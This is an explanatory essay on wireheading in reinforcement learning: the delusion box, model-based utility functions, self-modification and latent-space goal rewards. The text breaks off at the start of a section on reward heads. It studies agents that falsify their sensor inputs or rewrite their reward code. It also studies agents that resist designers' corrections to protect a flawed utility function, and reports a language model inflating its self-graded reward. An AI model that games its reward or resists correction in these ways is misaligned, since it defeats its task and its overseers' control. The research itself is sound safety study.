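# Do latent-space rewards give AI agents a model-based utility function that avoids wireheading?

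## Wireheading and the difference between a sensor reading and a state of the world

Wireheading happens when an AI agent raises its measured reward by interfering with how that reward is produced or measured, without doing the intended task. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the name to laboratory rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers. An agent that maximizes a number seems to have the same incentive, because the number is only evidence about the world. Designers would prefer an agent that aims at the state of the world, but the agent learns about the world through its sensors and may be able to change their readings.

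### A robot, a cup and a drawer

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behavior earns the most reward. Suppose a robot with a single camera has to put a cup in a kitchen drawer. The *agent* is the program that chooses the robot's movements. The *environment* is everything outside that program, including the cup, the drawer, the arm and the camera. The environment's *state* includes where the cup is, whether the drawer is open and whether there is tape on the camera lens. The agent never receives the state, only an *observation*, which here is the current camera image. It responds with an *action*, a movement of the arm, which changes the state and leads to the next image. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has received. The *reward* is a number that scores each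 step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes in response to actions and the agent gets a noisy or partial signal of it. Its example is a maze where the same image of a door fits many different locations. The cup robot has the same problem once the drawer is shut, because the image is the same whether the cup is inside or on the floor behind the robot. The robot can tell the two cases apart only from the history, by whether it put the cup in before the drawer closed.

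Suppose the designers write a short program that checks each image and gives a reward of 1 if it detects a cup lying in the drawer and 0 otherwise. The program responds to pixels, although the designers care about the cup. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would reflect how well the agent does the task, from the observed reward, which is whatever the reward process outputs. While the camera works as expected, the two mostly agree, and an agent that maximizes the observed reward also does the task.

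### Tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input

The robot can break that agreement in two ways. If it can write to the computer that runs the reward program, it can install a program that always returns 1. This is reward-function tampering, which means changing the code or process that computes the reward. If it can't reach the computer, it can hold a photograph of a cup in a drawer up to the lens. This is input tampering, in which the reward program runs as written but on a misleading image.

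Everitt and colleagues give a partly real example of reward-function tampering. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. For input tampering, they imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They also build a small grid world in which the agent earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds to its own lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

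What counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes the input to its reward program, but that is acceptable. Everitt and colleagues therefore use the term "input tampering" only when the agent pushes the relation between the task-relevant features (cup, drawer) and the image outside its intended range. They refer to task-relevant features because a camera with a photograph in front of it still works correctly, but the photograph breaks the link between the image and the cup. Tampering with the reward program and tampering with its input also call for different defenses. Engineers can secure a reward program and test it on any input they like, since it is a function from strings of bits to numbers. The function that turns kitchens into images is much harder to test because its input is a whole kitchen.

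Everitt and colleagues note that "wireheading" sometimes refers to tampering with the reward code, while Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tie it to the observation channel. The broad sense of the word covers both. Reward hacking is a broader category that also includes exploiting a badly chosen reward without corrupting any readings. For example, if the designers reward the robot each time the cup enters the drawer, it could lift the cup out and put it back all day while every sensor reading is accurate.

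Simulated agents can learn to tamper with their reward inputs when doing so is easy. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, the agents earned reward for relieving three internal needs. In some runs, one action reset the needs, which is input tampering because it changes the values that the reward function takes as input. Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without that action and in 2 of 80 runs with it. This is good evidence that a learning agent can fail at a task because it can tamper with its reward signal. It is weaker evidence that the reward gives agents an incentive to abandon the task, since Metoyer also calculated that the best policy would reset the needs once or twice and then go on to the goal.

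### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) makes the classic argument about incentives by asking which ideal agents would choose to falsify their own observations. Its agents are modeled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each one by a prior probability and takes the action with the highest expected value. A utility function assigns every history a number between 0 and 1, and a horizon function sets how much each future step counts.

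They place a device, the delusion box, between the environment and the agent. The ordinary "inner" environment emits an observation, the box applies a function to it, and the agent receives the result. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action for the inner environment, and a program for the box to run. The initial program leaves every observation unchanged. For the cup robot, the box is like a small screen clipped over the lens, on which the robot can display any image.

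Their reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It can therefore program the box to write 1, the maximum, over the reward. Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let r̄ (below 1) be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. The value of trying the box is then greater than

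p × 1,

because an existing box pays 1 at every step, and the argument credits the attempt with nothing if there is no box. The value of honest work is less than

p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1,

because the argument generously supposes that honest work would earn a perfect 1 in a world without the box. Setting one bound against the other, the agent uses the box at the latest when

p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 0.67 when r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ = 0.9. The more reward the robot already gets without the box, the surer it must be that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

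The agent can do this without holding any false belief, because it has to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of the image unchanged. The robot may know that the cup is still standing on the counter, but this doesn't affect its choice because its utility depends only on the reward. Ring and Orseau compare the behavior to human drug use, except that this agent keeps its ability to reason and receive information.

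Hibbard says that their arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Africa and Ting have since proved a simpler case. Suppose a tampering action is available in every state and always yields a reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most some r below 1 on average. Tampering then beats every honest action by at least 1 − r, however much the agent discounts the future, because acting honestly for even one step loses at least that much reward on average. They also trained language models using the models' grades of their own work as reward. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B summarized news articles this way, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, its accuracy was about 0.20.

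Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward signal does not remove the problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and every step of delay halves the value. But the test for having reached the goal is a function of the observations, g(o₁, …, oₜ), so this is still an *observation-based utility*, and the right images pass the test wherever they come from. If the shortest sequence of images that passes has length n, and actually reaching the goal takes m actions, the agent will use the box whenever p exceeds 2 to the power n − m. For example, if a single frame of the cup in the drawer passes and putting the cup there takes ten movements, p need only exceed 1/512. Because this agent has to replace the images themselves, it can no longer see the kitchen. An agent that earns utility for correct predictions ends up in a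 similar state, because it programs the box to output something perfectly predictable.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, gets higher utility the less probable its history was beforehand, so it looks for observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible. The box's display comes from a program the agent supplied, so it can help establish that a box exists but cannot distinguish among the many environments that contain a box and differ in what lies behind it. The robot has to look at the kitchen to find out which kitchen it is in. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser 2013), Orseau explains that knowledge, unlike rewards, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would put there.

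Ring and Orseau argue this only for an optimal agent that already has the true environment, and they conclude only that it will not "consistently" use the box. Orseau conceded in the same interview that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Something similar happened in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents. Two versions that seek unpredictable observations stopped making progress in exploring a grid world after about 150 steps, because they had found a tile that gave reward at random and became fixated on the noise. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed a successor to the 2011 agent that does not count noise as information, but it still does not have the goal of getting the cup into the drawer. Hibbard objected that knowledge-seeking utility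 functions are very specialized, and wanted an approach that would serve a variety of agents designed by humans.

### Encoders, latent states, world models and goals

Ring and Orseau's agents reason over entire histories and vast sets of environments, which no real robot can do. Deep reinforcement learning agents instead use neural networks to compress their observations. A camera image may contain hundreds of thousands of pixel values, but the cup robot needs only a few facts from them. An *encoder* is a network that maps an observation o to a much shorter vector of numbers z, which the survey *World Models* (2026) writes as z = enc(o). Engineers can also train a decoder to predict the next image from z, so that the encoder learns to keep what matters for prediction.

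The vector z is the *latent state*. If it depends only on the current image, a good photograph held up to the lens will yield much the same vector as the real drawer. Many agents therefore carry information forward from earlier steps. In the scheme described in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent predicts its next latent state from the current one and its chosen action, then corrects the prediction with the encoding of the new image. The latent state then approximates a *belief state*, a summary of the whole history that the agent uses to predict and plan. The ideal belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the environment, which is intractable to compute exactly. A robot with a good belief state still represents the cup as being in the drawer after the drawer shuts. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) includes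 in its definition of a latent world model that the latent state stands in for the environment, "not merely for a compressed observation".

A *world model* is an agent's learned predictor of how its situation changes as it acts. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines it as a model that takes an interaction history and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts how the task-relevant aspects of the environment may evolve. It can predict pixels, latent states, objects or rewards. The cup robot can use such a model to compare reaching from the left with reaching from the right before it moves its arm. If the model is good enough, it can also predict what the camera will show after the robot puts a photograph in front of the lens.

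*Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* trains one policy to reach many goals, with the current goal as an extra input. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 when the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. This gives the learner little information, so designers often reward similarity instead, for example the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the current state and the goal. The designers of the cup robot could use a *latent-goal reward* by encoding a picture of a cup in a drawer and rewarding the robot for bringing its latent state close to that encoding.

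A robot built this way computes its reward from its own latent state, so there is no outside reward for a delusion box to overwrite. This closely resembles Hibbard's reply to Ring and Orseau, which was to define utility over the inferred states of the agent's learned model, a *model-based utility function*, so that falsified readings would bring no gain. The latent state is the state of the agent's model, which is a reason to think latent-goal rewards realize that design and remove the incentive to wirehead. However, the latent state is still computed from sensor readings, so a photograph that changes the readings can change the reward. Everitt and colleagues considered rewards computed from belief states in general and concluded that they solve the input-tampering problem only under certain conditions. For this robot, one condition is that the reward function can tell correctly from the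 belief state whether the cup is in the drawer.

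## Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Ring and Orseau's agents go wrong because their utility functions take observations as input, and Hibbard proposed changing the input. The idea came from introspection. While writing, Hibbard could neither see nor hear the family dogs, but concluded that they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. This judgment came from a mental model of the house, built from past observations. Someone who cares about the dogs in this way has a reason to keep the model accurate, and so to avoid delusions about them.

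### From a history to a model, and from the model to a utility

A model-based utility function turns this into a calculation with two steps. In the first step the agent looks for the program that best explains its history:

λ(h) = argmax over q of P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and q is a program that might be running the environment. P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in response to the actions. The prior probability ρ(q) is 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves it. λ(h) is the program that maximizes P(h | q)ρ(q). Ring and Orseau's agents spread their belief over many programs, whereas this agent uses only one, which may be stochastic.

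Hibbard illustrates P(h | q) with a program that ignores the agent's actions and emits 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin produces them with probability 0.125, so the agent prefers the coin program if it is even one bit shorter. After ten observations with eight 1s, the biased program gives the history almost seven times the probability that the coin program does, so the agent prefers the biased program even if it is one bit longer.

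The second step computes the utility of a history from the internal states of the winning program:

u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), with q = λ(h)

Each z is one possible history of q's internal states. The function u_q scores each z, and each score is weighted by the probability of z given the agent's past actions and observations.

For the cup robot from the previous section, let u_q be 1 when the cup is in the drawer and 0 otherwise. The sum then reduces to the probability that the cup is in the drawer. Suppose this probability is 0.6 when the robot considers holding a photograph of a cup in a drawer up to its lens. If its model is right, the camera will then show a cup in a drawer whether or not the real cup is there. By Bayes' theorem the new probability is 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6, so the photograph does not raise the robot's utility. A utility computed from the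 image alone would rise to 1.

The calculation depends on h including the robot's actions. If the robot had no record of holding up the photograph, it would take the same image as good news. Hibbard makes the general point that a utility function that leaves out actions can't account for the agent having blocked its own view.

### Three hidden variables and a switch

Hibbard tests the idea on an environment with three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. They change at every step by these rules:

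- s becomes (r xor v) with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01. (The "xor" of two values is true when exactly one of them is true.)
- r becomes the previous value of s.
- v becomes the previous value of r.

The agent has two sensors, o and p, which normally show s and v. Its action has four parts, a, b, c and d. While b is true, a delusion box makes the sensors show whatever the agent has put into c and d. Part a is a guess and does not affect the environment or the sensors. The utility is 1 when the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" by either sensor, and 0 otherwise. That variable is r, but the agent has to find this out.

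The agent starts with a training phase, in which a different utility function makes it explore and learn a model. With b off, the two sensor readings run through a cycle of seven pairs, except for occasional random flips. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of a place in a cycle of seven, so there must be a third. If the agent overwrites its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes without losing count, so the environment must store the variables outside the sensors. Hibbard ran a small program through 1,458 candidate rule sets of the shortest possible form, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. Hibbard argues that the agent will learn the true model but does not prove it, because an unlucky run of coincidences could still teach the agent a different one.

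Once the agent has the right model, Hibbard proves that it will leave the box off. With one relevant hidden variable, the utility becomes

u(h) = P(r is true | h) if the guess is "true", and P(r is false | h) if the guess is "false".

If the two probabilities are both 0.5, the agent's expected utility is 0.5 whatever it guesses. If one is higher, the agent guesses the more probable value, and its expected utility equals that higher probability. It therefore does best when the history makes the value of r as certain as possible. The model predicts that switching on b will cut off the readings of s and v. The agent could still extrapolate from older readings, but each step has a 0.01 chance of a flip that it would not see. Futures with b on therefore have lower expected utility, so the agent keeps b off.

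### What blindness costs

The size of the loss follows from the rules. Since r and v are delayed copies of s, each new s is the xor of its values two and three steps earlier, except when the random flip occurs. While the sensors are clear, the agent always guesses right, because r is the previous value of s, which sensor o has just shown.

A blind agent has to run the rules forward from the last values it saw, and an unseen flip keeps coming back. It changes s at once, again two, three and four steps later, and then in the same pattern every seven steps. The current value of s therefore depends on the flips at 4 of every 7 unseen steps. Call the number of steps that matter k. The agent's estimate is right if an even number of those k steps had a flip. Each additional one shrinks the estimate's advantage over a coin toss by a factor of 0.98, so the guess is right with probability

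(1 + 0.98^k) / 2.

| Unseen steps | k | Probability that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 200 | 0.51 |

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives rounder figures for the same example, 0.99 with clear sensors and 0.5 without them. The 0.99 is slightly too low because o has already shown the answer, and 0.5 is the value that the guess approaches after a long time.

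In the same environment, an agent whose utility is 1 whenever sensor o reads "true" averages 0.5 with the box off, because s is true half the time in the long run. It gets 1 at every step by switching the box on and setting c to true. For Hibbard's agent, switching the box on instead lowers utility from 1 towards 0.5.

If the 0.99 were exactly 1, the 0.98 in the formula would also become 1, and a blind agent would keep guessing correctly forever. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model places no value on further observation. Such an agent has no reason either to switch the box on or to leave it off. In the 2015 book, he replies that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly.

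### How far the example generalizes

Hibbard takes the proof to show that model-based agents in general will not delude themselves, because to maximize utility they have to sharpen the probabilities in the sum, which requires them to keep looking. This is too strong for many utility functions. In the example, the agent gets utility by guessing a variable, so knowledge directly raises its utility. The cup robot gets utility when the cup is in the drawer, whether or not it knows. The probability it expects to have after looking equals the probability it has now, so looking raises its expected utility only if it might then do something different, such as picking the cup up off the floor. Once the drawer is shut and there is nothing left to do, the robot is indifferent between watching the kitchen and watching a photograph.

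A weaker claim does carry over. If the utility depends only on the cup, and the photograph doesn't move the cup, then the robot's own model predicts no gain from throwing information away. That removes the incentive to tamper, but it does not give the robot an incentive to protect its camera. Hibbard acknowledges as a limitation that his demonstration rests on examples, not on a proof about a broad class of agents.

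The proof also assumes that the agent's model is correct, including that b disconnects the sensors. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, concedes that the approach needs an accurate model but argues that an agent with a bad one will fail in simpler ways. For example, someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This argument is fair for gross errors, but a robot could have an excellent model of cups and drawers and be wrong only about what happens to its camera when something covers the lens. It would then work well until it tried covering the lens with the photograph.

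In Hibbard's other example, the utility depends on a variable that the agent does observe. The agent's only sensor shows this variable, s, unless the agent overwrites the reading. s keeps its value for four steps before the environment redraws it at random. The utility is 1 when the agent's previous guess equals "the environment variable that is observed". An agent that leaves the sensor alone guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. An agent that overwrites the reading averages 0.5 in the long run, so again the agent does not use the box.

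This result depends on Hibbard's agent matching the phrase "the environment variable that is observed" to s, the variable behind the sensor. If the agent matched the same phrase to the sensor reading o, it would wirehead, because it could guess "true", switch on the box, write "true" into the reading and collect 1 at every step instead of 0.875.

### Matching a specification to a learned model

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program the model in advance and define the utility function on it directly. If they know nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard doubts that anything else would work either, because even a reward signal works only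 if the environment gives the agent accurate information about what it should do.

The physical world falls between the two. Here the designers supply a *specification*, a description that the agent will match to some structure in the model once it has learned one. "The variable that is not observed" is a specification. So is "1 when John Smith is healthy", for which the agent would have to find John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard allows almost any format, including text, sounds, tables and images, so a picture of a cup in a drawer would qualify. He doesn't explain how the matching works and assumes that the utility function includes algorithms for it.

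A specification may match nothing in the model, or it may match several things, for example if there were two unobserved variables. The agent then fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Hibbard therefore says the approach will not work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work for agents designed to act in the physical world, where human designers can make valid assumptions about what the agent will find.

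A match can also be lost when the agent improves its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer basic objects, and the goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's states, so that the old utility function can score them. The translation should let each model simulate the other as closely as possible, both in how states change and in what the sensors show.

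De Blanc's test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four positions until it discovers a fifth. In the best of ten runs, a search for the translation mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. The corridor is also an easy case because the sensors distinguish both ends from the middle and so identify the position that matters.

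Learned neural networks make the matching harder still. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a utility agent evaluates its own internal representation of the state. If the designers can't interpret that representation, as in a neural network, they may find it very hard to write a good utility function over it by hand. Everitt and Hutter count this as a disadvantage compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the designers only have to send a reward. They propose that the agent infer the utility function from the reward signal.

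### Direct wireheading

Even if the agent's model is right and the designers can define any function over the model's states, the agent may still wirehead, because the condition of its sensors is part of the state of the world. Everitt and Hutter split the state into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion function d, which describes what the agent's sensors do to the true reward before the agent receives it. The function d returns the reward unchanged if the sensors are untouched, but might return 1 for every input if they are rigged.

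They then define the utility of a state as d applied to the true reward in that state. This utility is a function of the state of the world, but it is highest where the agent has rigged its sensors to report 1. They call it *direct wireheading* when an agent uses self-delusion to satisfy its utility function, rather than to distort the evidence about which utility function it should have. The equivalent for the cup robot would be a utility of 1 in every state where the camera chip registers a cup in a drawer. That utility is also a function of the kitchen's state, and the photograph gives it a value of 1.

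Everitt and Hutter also show what is enough to rule this out. If the utility depends only on the inner state, then the expected utility of an action a is

V(a) = Σ over inner states of P(inner state | a) · u(inner state),

and the delusion function drops out of the sum, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. If the delusion can shift the utility of a state by at most some small ε, it can shift the expected utility by at most ε too. A footnote records Hibbard's objection, in private communication, that model-based utility functions differ in spirit from functions of the inner state. Everitt and Hutter reply that a similar argument seems to apply to both.

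A 2012 exchange on the forum LessWrong raised the same difficulty. *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* proposed defining utility over the agent's actions and the entire program that runs the world, and concluded that such an agent would be in no danger of wireheading. A commenter, Anja, objected that designers would still have to specify which combinations of program and actions contain delusion boxes to score them correctly. Everitt and Hutter's result partly answers this objection, because a utility that depends only on the cup needs no list of the ways to fool a camera. However, the designers still have to identify the cup in the program's state, rather than something that merely correlates with it, such as the image on the chip.

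Learning the utility function from rewards does not obviously help. Everitt and Hutter note that the self-deluding function is defined as the reward the agent receives, so it agrees with every reward, even if someone has rigged the sensors. No reward data can therefore count against it. They suggest that its prior probability may be low enough to keep the incentive to self-delude small.

### Would the agent change its utility function?

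Besides tampering with its inputs, an agent might rewrite its utility function, which is a form of reward-function tampering. Hibbard considers agents that choose, at every step, both an action and the policy they will follow from then on, and proves that such an agent will keep its policy. If some replacement policy had a strictly higher value, it would have to do better at some later point in the history, because the agent scores both policies with its present utility function. This contradicts the fact that the present policy already picks the best available pair of action and successor policy at every point. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement. It does not require the utility function to be model-based.

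Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that whether an agent chooses to change its utility function depends on how it scores the future. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it reset its utility function to "return 1". If the program scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, the reset is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the maximum for any policy. If the program scores the future with its present utility function and foresees how the reset would change its play, it will not make the change, because its later self would no longer try to win.

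An agent may also use its present utility function but fail to foresee that a modification will change its later actions. Such an agent is indifferent to modifying itself and may do so by accident. Hibbard's proposition holds even for this agent, because it shows only that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that do foresee these effects. Whichever optimal policy such an agent starts with, any modification it actually makes leaves its behavior optimal by the original utility function. They add that the result does not cover tampering with the inputs, so the chess program might still alter the board display.

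An agent that protects its utility function also protects any mistakes in it, so Everitt, Filan and colleagues expect it to resist designers who try to correct them. This is more than an occasional problem for model-based utility functions, because each is only as good as the model it is computed from. Hibbard observes in the 2015 book that the agent should recompute both the model and the utility function as its history grows, but may calculate that removing these updates from its design would give better results by its current approximate utility function. The book's first remedy is to use two agents. The first learns the model without acting, for as long as the designers choose, and the second then acts on a utility function computed from that model.

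## How deep reinforcement learning agents compute rewards in latent space

Hibbard's two-agent remedy separates learning a model from acting on a score computed from that model. Some deep reinforcement learning systems separate the two in a similar way, while others learn the model and the behavior together. In all of them, a number computed from latent vectors guides the agent's actions. The systems differ in what the number represents, which vectors go into it, and whether the agent computes it while training a policy or just before each action.

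Most designs fall into four families. Some reward a policy for bringing the latent state close to the encoding of a goal. Others use no policy and instead search before each move for actions that a world model predicts will end near the goal. A third family trains a reward head, a network that predicts from the latent state the reward the agent received. The fourth trains a critic, a network that estimates how soon or how probably the agent will reach a goal.

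### Distance to a goal embedding as a reward

Suppose the cup robot's encoder turns each camera image into two numbers. The current image gives z = (1, 2), and a picture of the cup in the drawer gives z_g = (4, 6). The differences are 3 and 4, so the straight-line distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the reward is −5. If the robot moves the cup and the new image gives (3, 4), the distance falls to √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24 and the reward rises to −2.24. Other systems use the squared distance (25, then 5) or the sum of the absolute differences (7, then 3). A sparse version gives a reward of 1 when the distance is below a threshold and 0 otherwise, so with a threshold of 3 the robot would get 0 and then 1.

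RIG (Nair et al., 2018) used a latent-space reward to let an agent practice without a task. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) describes how it works. The agent draws a random latent vector as an "imagined" goal, then acts for a fixed number of steps or until the encoding of its current image is close enough to the goal. The reward depends only on these two latent vectors. RIG's encoder is part of a variational autoencoder, which maps an image to a probability distribution over latent vectors and reconstructs the image from a sample. Training reduces the reconstruction error and keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so a random draw from that distribution can serve as a goal.

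RIG adds the images its agent collects to the encoder's training data, so the encoder keeps changing while the policy learns. Castanet and colleagues point out that this also changes the meaning of the policy's inputs, and that a delayed copy of the encoder can reduce the effect. Their system, DRAG, keeps RIG's loop but adds a second network that gives more weight to the kinds of images the autoencoder has seen too rarely. LEXA, a 2021 system by Mendonca and colleagues, instead trained its goal-reaching policy inside a world model. It rewarded the policy either for the cosine similarity of latent vectors or for a lower estimate of the number of steps left.

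More recent systems often finish training the encoder before the policy starts to learn. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) starts with demonstration videos that contain no actions or rewards. It turns each frame into a graph of the objects in it and the distances between them, and a neural network turns the graph into a latent vector. One training loss pulls together the vectors of frames that show the same stage of the task in different demonstrations, and another makes each vector retain the objects' types and positions. The graph leaves out the robot's arm, which would otherwise account for much of the change between frames.

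Protopapa and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a policy on the reward

r_t = −‖z_t − z_g‖ + β · [p_t ≥ τ].

Here z_g is the average encoding of the demonstrations' last frames, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. The bracket equals 1 when a small classifier gives a probability p_t of at least τ that the task is complete, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β sets the size of this bonus, which was added because several states can lie close to the goal in latent space without meeting the condition for success. For a task with several stages, the method cuts the demonstrations where the reward changes sharply and trains a separate encoder, goal and policy for each stage. Across four long simulated tasks, the policies succeeded 74.4% of the time on average, about 25 percentage points more than with a handwritten reward that had access to privileged data.

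GORDON's latent vector describes one frame but also carries some information about earlier frames, because an object that has moved keeps extra weight for the rest of the episode. No outside process scores the agent, although it learns what the goal looks like from demonstrations. Designers can also replace the goal image with a sentence and have a frozen vision-language model score how well the current image matches the sentence.

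### Planning toward a goal embedding

A distance reward scores states that the agent has already reached, and training gradually builds those scores into a policy. A latent planner scores states that it has only predicted, and it does so each time it has to choose actions. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use the standard form. The planner encodes the current image o₀ and the goal image o_g, then runs a candidate sequence of actions through the world model:

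ẑ₀ = enc(o₀),  ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(ẑₜ, aₜ)

C(a₀, …, a_{T−1}) = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²,  with z_g = enc(o_g)

C is the planning loss, and the planner searches for the actions that minimize it. In the two-number example, a plan predicted to end at (3, 4) has a loss of 5, and a plan that leaves the robot at (1, 2) has a loss of 25. The loss depends only on the last predicted vector, so what happens along the way doesn't affect it.

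Trying every plan is impossible, so most of these systems use the *cross-entropy method*, which samples plans and concentrates on the region where the good ones lie. With the settings of Maes and colleagues, it works like this:

1. Give every number in the plan a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw 300 plans from these distributions.
3. Run each plan through the world model and compute its cost C.
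4. Keep the 30 cheapest plans, which are called elites.
5. Replace each distribution's mean and variance with those of the elites. If the elites' values for one number average 0.8 with a variance of 0.2, the next draws center on 0.8 and scatter less.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, up to 30 times in a block-pushing task called Push-T and 10 times in the other tasks, and take the final mean as the plan.
7. Execute the plan, encode the new camera image and start again.

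Each plan looks five predictions ahead, with each prediction spanning five movements. One decision in Push-T can therefore take 300 × 30 = 9,000 plans and 45,000 predictions. The method may not find the best plan, and it becomes harder to apply as the number of action dimensions grows. Since the world model is differentiable, a planner could instead follow the gradient of C with respect to the actions. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Push-T. The gradient method reached the goal in 28% of trials and the cross-entropy method in 86%, or 90% when the agent replanned along the way. A plan with a low predicted cost can still fail when the agent executes it.

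Latent planners differ mainly in where the encoder comes from. Zhou and colleagues use DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images, and train only the predictor, on recorded sequences of images and actions. The encoder processes one frame at a time and turns each into 196 vectors of 384 numbers. A single image does not show how fast things are moving, so the predictor can use several past frames. Success on Push-T rose from 76% with one frame to 92% with three. The goal encoding still comes from one image, so the final comparison is between encodings of single frames.

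*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same scheme to real robot arms. Its encoder learned from 22 million samples, mostly video clips, by predicting the encodings of hidden patches. The frozen encoder then encodes the robot's camera frames one by one. A predictor called V-JEPA 2-AC, trained on under 62 hours of robot video without rewards or task labels, also receives the arm's measured position. The planning loss is the sum of absolute differences, and the arm executes only the first action before planning again. Planning one step ahead with 10 rounds of 800 samples takes 16 seconds per action. Using two intermediate goal images, two robots in laboratories outside the training data picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%.

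Unlike these two systems, LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels. Its loss is the squared error in predicting the next frame's encoding, plus a penalty that pushes the encodings toward a normal distribution. The penalty keeps the encoder from mapping every image to the same vector. The encoder turns each frame into 192 numbers. The training data contain no rewards, and the weights stay fixed during planning.

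Later planners keep the goal distance but change how the encoder is trained or how the agent searches for plans. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder on two further tasks, recovering the action from two consecutive latent vectors and predicting physical measurements such as positions and velocities. The agent gets no reward from outside, but its encoder learns from outside measurements. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, 87% of trials succeeded, against a published 74% for LeWorldModel. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the end of a plan in one step instead of feeding each prediction back into the model, and starts the search from a plan that a trained network proposes. It averaged 96.5% success on four tasks at about 11 milliseconds per plan, while LeWorldModel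 averaged 82.4% at about 730 milliseconds in the same tests.

The planning loss does not itself measure success. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, use the same loss for this whole class of planners but define success as the probability that the chosen actions really lead to the goal image.

### Reward heads on latent states

A reward head is trained to predict a reward signal from the latent state. For the cup robot, that signal could be the output of the designers' program that checks each image for a cup in the drawer. The agent then uses the head to score predicted futures, for which it has no camera images.

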